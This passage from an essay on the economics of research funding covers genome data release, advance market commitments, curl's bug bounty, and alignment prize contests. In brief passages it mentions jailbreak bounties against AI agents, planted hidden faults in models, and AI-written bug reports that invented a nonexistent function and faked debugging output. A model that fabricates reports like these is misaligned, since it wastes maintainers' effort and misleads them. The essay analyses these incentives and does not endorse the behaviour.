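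Celera's restrictions seem to have done more damage per gene, partly because companies had to negotiate over any product they developed. At UK Biobank, drug companies got a head start that ended on an agreed date, but the data did not then become public as the 1000 Genomes data had. Researchers must apply, show that their work concerns health and serves the public interest, and analyze the genomes on UK Biobank's own platform. UK Biobank's *Our funding* states that researchers cannot download the genomes.

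### What became scarce instead

Once sequencing was cheap, other inputs limited research, much as the theory of bottleneck inputs predicts.

All of UK Biobank's genomes were sequenced on machines made by the American company Illumina. In 2014 Illumina began selling a system that it said could sequence a genome for $1,000. It sold the system only in sets of ten machines, which cost at least $10 million. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Illumina from buying Pacific Biosciences, a smaller rival, arguing that the purchase would protect Illumina's monopoly. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2020.

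The cost series is consistent with weak competition among suppliers. The cost fell only about threefold from late 2015 to 2022, from under $1,500 to $500, whereas halving every two years would have cut it about ninefold. The centers' costs include what they pay for machines and chemicals, so the series includes suppliers' profit margins. The slowdown could also mean that engineers had already made the easiest improvements.

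Competition increased in 2022. A new company, Ultima Genomics, announced a $100 genome, and Illumina announced a machine that it said would bring the cost down to $200. The Chinese company MGI was also able to start selling its machines in the United States after a long patent dispute with Illumina. The $100 and $200 figures are the companies' own claims about the cost of running their machines and are not directly comparable with NHGRI's figures.

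Interpretation was another limit. In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis published an article called "The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?" She expected specialists' time to cost far more than sequencing. A typical genome differs from the reference in millions of places, and a doctor needs to know which difference, if any, explains a patient's illness. Mardis meant the $100,000 figure as a warning and had not measured it, and software has since automated much of the routine work. But a list of differences still does not explain a disease, and scientists know little about the 98 percent of the genome that does not code for proteins.

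AI may reduce this cost. In September 2026 Google released predictions of the effects of all 9 billion possible single-base changes to the human genome. *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (Constantin, 2026) reports that academics can use the predictions for free and that Google will offer commercial access through its cloud service. Celera also made its data free for academic research and charged companies. The predictions still need checking before a doctor relies on them.

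Storage is a modest expense, but it continues for as long as the data are kept, whereas each person is sequenced only once. The UK Biobank genomes take up 27.5 petabytes, according to Inside Precision Medicine, or about 56 gigabytes per person. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $6.6 million a year.

### Health records and permission

A genome is much more useful when researchers can link it to the person's medical history. UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to share their records, and copying a file costs almost nothing. But the charity could not easily get family doctors' records for participants in England, though it could for those in Scotland and Wales.

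The doctors would have been legally responsible for any misuse of the data, and they gained little from sharing it. BioNews' *UK Biobank will be able to access participants GP data* reports that UK Biobank wrote to every practice in 2023 asking for the records, and that the British Medical Association refused to endorse the letter. In February 2026, four years after the last genome was sequenced, the government made the national health service responsible for the data instead of the doctors. UK Biobank (2026) expects the records to double the number of recorded cases of some conditions, including dementia and asthma.

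The same decision covers other large studies, according to HDR UK's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026). Cheaper sequencing had only made the missing records more valuable, and the government solved the problem by changing who was liable.

Two months later UK Biobank closed its research platform. In his *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026), the British minister Ian Murray reported that sellers had advertised participants' data on Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites. At least one of three listings appeared to contain data from all 500,000 volunteers, though not their names or addresses. Alibaba did not think anyone had bought the data before it removed the listings. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), someone had taken the data from the platform in breach of the researchers' contract.

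Removing names does not fully protect participants. GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* reports that an earlier *Guardian* investigation found researchers had accidentally posted participants' data online while sharing computer code. With one volunteer's permission, journalists found the volunteer's record using only a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

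The closure shut out more than 20,000 researchers, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. UK Biobank postponed new data releases until the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026). In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases, with stricter checks on researchers and their institutions. Each genome had cost little to produce, but for at least five months most researchers could not use the collection, which had cost £230 million.

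### Genomes that few people collected, and data that stayed private

Sequencing costs the same whatever a person's ancestry, but funders did not pay to sequence all groups equally. In 2019 the geneticist Alicia Martin and colleagues reported that about 79 percent of participants in studies linking DNA to diseases were of European descent, although this group makes up about 16 percent of the world's population. Predictions of disease risk based on these studies are less accurate for everyone else.

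The shortage fits the earlier argument that an equal price cut for all kinds of research does not change the mix a funder buys. Wealthy countries pay for most studies and recruit mainly their own residents, and many of the people who would gain from more diverse data do not fund research. Cheaper sequencing also does not reduce the cost of recruitment, clinics and medical records.

The NIH-funded All of Us program made progress toward an explicit diversity target. By 2024 it had sequenced about 245,000 people, 46 percent of them from racial and ethnic minorities underrepresented in medical research. Genomics England's *More diverse genomic datasets could improve equity in rare conditions diagnoses* makes a similar case for people with rare diseases.

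Existing public data can also make new data cheaper, but mainly for the groups it covers. Our Future Health, a British study, measured 686,416 positions in each participant's DNA with an inexpensive test. It then used genomes from UK Biobank to estimate about 160 million others, according to Our Future Health's *Release 14*. This technique, called imputation, relies on sequenced people who share stretches of DNA with the participant. It is less accurate for people whose ancestry is rare in the reference data, so a shortage of genomes from one group in a public collection can also reduce the quality of later data on that group.

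Meanwhile, some of the largest collections were private. The consumer testing company 23andMe collected DNA from about 15 million customers, though it tested selected positions in the genome instead of sequencing all of it. In 2018 GSK invested $300 million in the company and became its exclusive partner for developing drugs from the data. Customers could choose whether their data was used for research, but outside scientists could not freely download the collection.

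Cheap DNA testing allowed 23andMe to build one of the world's largest genetic databases, but did not make that database a public good. When the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its customers' data was among the assets that could be sold. Regeneron, a drug company, initially agreed to pay $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then bought most of the business for $305 million, or about $20 per customer.

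### Low cost, rules and public money

The four cases below differ in cost, funding and rules on data release. They show that low cost was neither necessary nor sufficient for data to be made public.

| Collection | Cost of reading DNA | Who paid | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Very high | Governments and charities | Everyone, usually within a day |
| Celera | High | Investors and subscribers | Academics on restricted terms, and companies that paid |
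| UK Biobank | Low | Government, charity and four drug companies | The companies for nine months, then approved researchers |
| 23andMe | Low | Customers and investors | The company and its research partners |

Lower sequencing costs made large collections possible. At the 2006 price of $14 million each, UK Biobank's genomes would have cost almost $7 trillion, which no public budget could have covered, whatever the release rules. The amount of public data is the number of genomes laboratories sequence multiplied by the share they release. Cost mostly determines the number, while rules and funding strongly influence the share. Because the two factors multiply, it makes little sense to credit any one cause with a certain percentage of the data.

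The cases also don't show how far public data falls short of the efficient amount. Sequencing the first genome cost $500 million to $1 billion, and sequencing UK Biobank's half a million cost £230 million, so spending stayed within the same order of magnitude while output rose from one genome to half a million. This resembles the case in which every doubling of research adds the same value and total spending stays constant. But two projects with different goals can't show how spending changed across the whole market.

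Public and charitable funders paid for more than half of UK Biobank's sequencing, including the first phase. The drug companies might have sequenced the volunteers' genomes themselves, but they would have had much less reason to share the results. Public money seems to have paid for access to the data as well as more genomes.

### Two differences from safety research

Genome sequencing has an accepted standard of accuracy. For the older method, NHGRI counted only bases with at most a 1 percent chance of error. Modern machines read each part of a genome about 30 times, so software can compare the readings and correct most random errors. Cheaper sequencing therefore also made much of the checking cheaper. AI safety research has no equivalent standard, and repeating a test does not correct a mistaken assumption behind it.

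The public project could also sequence Celera's genes again, because every person carries a human genome. It did so, and Celera's control over them ended within two years. Outside researchers cannot recreate a closed frontier model in the same way. Funders could require safety researchers to publish their methods within a day, as the Bermuda Principles required for DNA sequences, but this would not give anyone access to a model its owner refuses to share.

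## Prizes, bounties and advance commitments

The laboratories that sequenced the first human genome received their money in advance, on condition that they published quickly. A funder can instead promise to pay only when somebody delivers a result, which directly raises the private return to research. If a developer would gain 2 from a safety project that costs 8, a reward of 6 or more makes the project worth doing.

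A prize goes to the first team that solves a stated problem, or to the best entry by a deadline. A bounty goes to everyone who submits an acceptable finding, such as a security flaw in a program. In an advance commitment, a sponsor promises to buy a future product at a set price if it meets a standard. Under all three, the researchers bear the loss when a project fails, whereas under an ordinary grant the funder does. But the sponsor has to describe the result beforehand and recognize it when it arrives.

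### What the sponsor has to know

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. According to the overview *Prizes vs Patents*, the main lesson is that the best choice depends on what the sponsor knows.

Suppose two laboratories could produce the same result, one for 20 and the other for 40, and the sponsor doesn't know which is cheaper. If the sponsor contracts with one of them, it may pick the more expensive one. A prize of 30 attracts only the cheaper laboratory. But a prize of 15 attracts neither, and a prize of 90 attracts both if they are equally likely to win, so together they spend 60 on a result that one could have produced for 20.

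Falling research costs make it harder to choose the size of a prize, because an amount that was barely enough one year may be far more than necessary the next. The sponsor could start low and raise the prize every month until someone claims it. In the example, the cheaper laboratory would claim it somewhere between 20 and 40, before the other had a reason to compete. The sponsor would not need to know either laboratory's cost.

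A patent requires even less knowledge, since the inventor's reward depends on what buyers will pay. But this also makes patents a poor fit for safety research that mostly protects people other than the buyers. The owner of a patented test for deceptive models would earn only what developers were willing to pay for it, however much everyone else gained.

*Prizes vs Patents* concludes that public rewards work best for inventions that are very valuable to society and easy to define. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that one can compare ways of funding research only within a specific creative environment. Much safety research is valuable enough to justify a prize but is hard to define.

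### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. That year, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward buying vaccines against it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who belonged to the expert group that helped design the program, review it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

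The commitment addressed what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose a factory costs 60 to build and can then make a country's vaccines for 10, and the country values them at 100. Once the factory exists, the country can offer 30. The firm accepts because 30 covers the 10 it costs to make the vaccines, but it loses 40 overall. A firm that expects this won't build the factory. If donors make a binding commitment beforehand to pay 80, the firm can build it and earn 10.

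The terms of the promise also affect how large a factory a firm builds. If donors add $10 to the price of each dose until a $1.5 billion fund runs out, a firm with no competitors will get the whole fund after selling 150 million doses, whether that takes one year or five. It therefore has little reason to build a large factory. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), by the same three economists, analyzes the problem formally and finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to market.

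The vaccine program, which began in 2009, tied the money to capacity. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. A firm that promised a share of the 200 million doses needed each year earned the same share of the fund, paid as a subsidy on its first sales. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million.

By 2018 nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries had received the full course, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life saved cost about $83.

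These figures show that the vaccine was worth buying, but not how much the commitment added, because manufacturers might have supplied it anyway. Kremer and colleagues roughly compared it with a rotavirus vaccine that the same international organization bought without a commitment. The pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had caught up only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine's. One comparison between two different diseases is weak evidence for so large a number, and the outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* call for further checks on the estimates.

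Activists objected that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that too low a price could have driven the firms away, which would have been far worse than overpaying. They calculate that $3.50 was the better offer if there was even a 4 percent chance of the firms refusing $2, although this threshold depends on how donors would have used the savings. They also concede that both firms kept supplying at $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

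The biggest limitation of this example for safety research is that the vaccine already existed. Rich countries were using one version, and versions for the strains common in developing countries were in late clinical trials, so the money paid more for factories than for discoveries. Kremer and colleagues think commitments for inventions further from completion might do more good, but they expect politics to favor nearly finished ones, because the companies making them lobby harder and politicians want results before they leave office. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, also see strong promise in the method but say it needs other measures alongside it.

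### Paying developers to use a safety method

An advance commitment rewards use as well as invention, so it could help get existing safety methods adopted. Suppose a foundation promises to pay the team behind an approved test $50,000 each time a developer runs it on a new model, for the first 40 models. The team could then earn up to $2 million.

In the vaccine program, countries paid part of the price themselves. Kremer and colleagues consider such payments a useful check against products that meet the technical standard but nobody wants. This check would not work as well for safety tests, because a developer may be happy to pay for a test that never finds anything wrong, so someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, would have to choose the tests.

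Hold-up is also a risk. A team that spends a year building a test for a closed model needs the model owner's permission to run it, and the owner can refuse once the work is done. To prevent this, the owner would have to promise access when the foundation promises money. Developers would also have reason to lobby for standards that their own models already meet, much as Kremer and colleagues expect vaccine makers to lobby for specifications that exclude their rivals.

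### What cheap labor does to a contest

Suppose a sponsor offers a prize of 100 for the best entry, everyone has an equal chance, and each entry costs e to produce. With k entrants, each can expect to win 100/k on average, so people keep entering until

100/k = e

Each entry costs the sponsor 1 to verify.

| Cost of producing an entry | Entrants | Total spending by entrants | Cost of verifying all entries |
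|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The entrants spend 100 in total in every case. But when an entry costs less to produce than to verify, verifying all the entries costs more than the prize. A smaller prize does not change the ratio of verification cost to prize. At an entry cost of 0.1, a prize of 10 attracts 100 entrants, and verifying their work costs 100, again ten times the prize.

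More entries can still make a solution more likely. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of solving the problem, ten entries succeed about 10 percent of the time and a thousand almost always do. How many entries the sponsor has to check depends on the type of reward. If the prize goes to the first valid solution, the sponsor can check entries in order of arrival and stop at the first success, after about 100 checks on average. If the prize goes to the best entry, the sponsor has to check all 1,000. In a bounty program, the sponsor also has to check every submission, because each valid one earns a payment.

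### How curl's bounty ended

Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices, from phones to cars. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, according to CoClaw, a website that summarizes the posts of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that curl offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that about one report in six had once been genuine, but that the rate fell to one in 20 or 30 as people began sending AI-written reports. One of these described an attack on a function that did not exist in curl and included faked output from a debugging tool.

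At a success rate of one in 20, a report of a minor flaw earns its sender $25 on average. That is too little for hours of work, but enough for someone who only has to prompt a chatbot. CoClaw reports that each submission took three or four members of the security team between 30 minutes and three hours each, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours per genuine flaw. At $150 an hour, that would cost at least $4,500, about four times the average reward.

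Stenberg tried asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after a few reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Publicly shaming people helped somewhat. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

It is unclear how much the bounty contributed to the problem. In early February Stenberg said that ending it might make little difference, and a member of his audience described a 600 percent rise in reports at a project that had never paid for them. Yet several other projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no such rise. After curl returned to its old reporting platform in March, the number of reports doubled, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. About 15 or 16 percent were now genuine, and nearly all showed signs of AI assistance.

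Better reports did not reduce the work of curl's maintainers, who had to confirm and fix many more real flaws. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. In November Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 reports at once. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The service also found one of curl's most serious flaws in years.

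Other programs have had similar trouble. In March 2026 Google began requiring stronger proof for some submissions to its open-source software bounty, such as a result that its testing system could reproduce, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). In October Google nevertheless stopped accepting reports of product flaws. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* (2026) adds that Intel suspended a bounty of up to $100,000 per flaw but did not confirm that AI was the reason.

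The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund jointly, paused for a different reason. It had spent 80 percent of its money on finding flaws and 20 percent on fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne, which runs the program, thought this balance had to change because AI had made flaws easier to find.

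Paying for repairs would also require verifying them. TechRadar cites a test by researchers at the security company 1Password in which about half of the AI-written fixes left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

### Four ways to limit the cost of verification

A sponsor can charge for entry. In the example where an entry costs 0.1 to produce, a fee of 1 reduces the number of entrants from 1,000 to 91, and the fees cover the full cost of verification. A refundable deposit is fairer to people with good work. One of Brockmeier's readers suggested charging $10 for a bug report and paying $20 if the bug is real. If writing the report cost nothing, a person would submit it only if it had at least an even chance of being right.

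Curl's maintainers rejected entry fees because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings might stay away. A sponsor that keeps the deposits also has a reason to reject good entries, so an independent judge would have to evaluate them.

Automatic scoring can make verification almost free, so the sponsor can benefit from many attempts. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, it let the agents test about 150 methods per failure. But the more entries there are, the more luck contributes to the winning score. If all entries are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will score about 3 points too high on average, and the best of 1,000 about 6.5 points too high. The sponsor can limit submissions and rescore the leading entries on a test that nobody has seen.

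When a machine cannot judge the work, the sponsor can screen entries in stages. Everyone submits a one-page summary, and only the best entries get a full review. But agents may write excellent summaries of poor work, so it is safer to ask for something hard to fake, such as a prediction that the sponsor can check with one experiment.

Finally, the sponsor can invite a few teams. This reduces verification work the most, but it requires the sponsor to know which teams are good, which a prize was supposed to make unnecessary. A less strict option is to require a record of accurate reports. Node.js, which paused its bounty program after losing funding (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*), has separately announced a minimum score on HackerOne's "Signal" measure of a reporter's reputation. Such a rule keeps out newcomers as well as careless reporters.

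The table applies each method to the contest with a prize of 100, an entry cost of 0.1 and a verification cost of 1. The figures are based on assumed costs of 0.01 for scoring an entry automatically and 0.05 for reading a summary.

| Method | Entries | Sponsor's verification cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open contest | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Entry fee of 1 | 91 | 0, after fees |
| Automatic scoring, then full checks of the best 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
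| Summaries, then full checks of the best 20 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Five invited teams | 5 | 5 |

### Contests for alignment ideas

Alignment researchers were running contests before AI agents could write entries. One of these, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019. According to the forum LessWrong, the prize's four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and its main difficulties were a lack of prestige and the demands on the organizers' time.

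In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, offered prizes for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge". The aim is to train a model to answer a straightforward question honestly whenever it knows the answer. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It also gave 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that its researchers could describe, for every training method they had considered, a case in which the model would still give bad answers despite knowing better. This gave the center a practical way to judge theoretical proposals, because a judge could reject a proposed solution by finding one such case, which is usually easier than proving that a method always works. The center planned to publish the proposals with these counterexamples,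 so the prizes rewarded progress on the problem rather than a finished solution.

Even so, an expert had to think about every proposal. At $150 an hour, spending nine hours on each would have cost about as much as the prizes. If cheap agents had brought in ten times as many proposals, the same money would have covered less than an hour on each. The center was already limiting its work in 2022. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it did not plan to spend time on proposals that arrived after the deadline.

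*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for work on goal misgeneralization, in which a model remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and on how to build an advanced system that lets people shut it down. The contests drew 118 submissions, and seven won prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. One of the organizers said that many core alignment problems, including these two, were not yet defined precisely enough to be graded quantitatively.

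It is hard to judge how many good ideas these contests produced, since nobody knows what research the winners would have done without them. The contests did attract people who had not worked on alignment before, which grant programs that rely on past publications do less well. Agents weaken this benefit too, since a strong entry no longer shows that its author has talent.

In December 2023, OpenAI announced a $10 million program for research on aligning superhuman systems. The program gave grants, so applicants described their plans and received money before doing the work, and OpenAI did not have to specify in advance what results it would pay for. Most of the large safety programs of 2025 and 2026 work the same way.

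### Which safety problems suit a reward

Bounties suit failures that anybody can reproduce. In 2023 Google added its AI chatbot to an existing bounty program. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten questions in a biological safety test. OpenAI screened applicants and could check a claim by running the prompt. Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a bounty for examples of AI agents misbehaving and gave entrants a template for making their examples reproducible.

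A bounty of this kind mostly brings in reports of problems that need fixing. If a thousand agents find a thousand ways around a safeguard, the developer learns little more than it would from the first hundred, but its staff have to sort through them all. Developers could instead pay only for the first example of each type of failure.

Prizes suit well-characterized failures where a hidden test can check the fix. But agents can already search for a fix to such a failure for about a thousand dollars, so a prize adds little unless the failure mainly harms third parties.

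Research on rare catastrophes is the hardest to reward, because nobody can score it reliably. Sponsors could make part of it measurable. For example, a sponsor could train ten models, give four of them a hidden fault, and reward the team whose method identifies the right four. If the sponsor chose the four at random, a guess would be right one time in 210, so a thousand guesses would almost certainly include a correct one. The sponsor would therefore have to use more models or test the winning method again on a new set. A method that finds planted faults may also miss faults that develop naturally in training.

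When a question is conceptual, such as whether a plan for controlling superhuman systems would work, experts have to judge which answers deserve a reward. They could spend that time doing the research or advising people who do it, so grants to a few trusted researchers probably make better use of the experts' time than an open contest.

### Paying in money, compute or model access

A prize is paid after the work is done, so entrants need another way to pay for compute. Suppose a project's compute costs 20 and the project has a one in four chance of success. A prize above 80 makes it worth trying on average, but a university group with a budget of 10 cannot enter, however large the prize. Developers and well-funded groups would therefore win most prizes for compute-heavy research. A staged contest could give compute to everyone who passes the first round.

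Money is usually the better payment if researchers can buy compute, since they can spend it on whatever they need. But they cannot buy access to an unreleased model.

Offering model access as the prize can also discourage low-quality entries. Suppose a serious researcher values six months of access to an unreleased model at 100. Somebody who only wants money, and cannot resell the access, might value it at 5. At an entry cost of 0.1, only about 50 such people would enter, instead of the 1,000 who would enter for a cash prize of 100. An independent panel could pick the winners, and the model's owner could agree in advance to admit them, so that it couldn't turn away its most likely critics.

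Sponsors can pay for verification where it is the scarcest input. Google, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers handle the growing number of AI-written reports, according to daily.dev's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. The money pays for AI tools that sort the reports, but tools cannot replace the maintainers' judgment about which flaws matter, and AI systems still misjudge the severity of the flaws they find.

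### Who pays for the prize

A prize increases the private return to research, but somebody has to fund the prize. In the first ten-party example, a prize of 5 would get the research done if each party contributed 0.5. But the parties have the same reason to free ride on the prize as on the research.

Conditional pledges can help. Suppose the prize exists only if all ten parties sign. A party that refuses saves 0.5 but loses a result worth 1, so it no longer gains by refusing. But the other nine could still fund the prize and come out ahead, and if the tenth party expects them to, it will refuse. The condition works only if the nine cannot change their minds, for example because a contract returns their money when anybody fails to sign.

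A pledge toward a prize is easier to make than a donation for research because donors pay nothing if the research fails. The vaccine commitment had only six donors, five of them governments, which made agreement easier. Voluntary pooling among many companies has raised far less. The Internet Bug Bounty paid out just over $1.5 million between 2012 and its pause in 2026, or about $110,000 a year, although much commercial software depends on the programs it covered. When it paused, Node.js lost its bounty because the project had no money of its own for rewards.

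Curl went without vulnerability reports in July, but paying customers kept their support, so a company worried about security had a reason to buy a contract. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected curl to fix any serious flaw for everyone, whether or not they paid.

Governments can fund prizes by taxing everyone who benefits or charging developers a levy, so they do not have to rely on voluntary contributions. Researchers may doubt that a future government will honor a prize, but setting the money aside in law could make a long-term promise more credible. Governments would still need experts to define and verify the results, and many of those experts work for developers that would be competing for the prizes.
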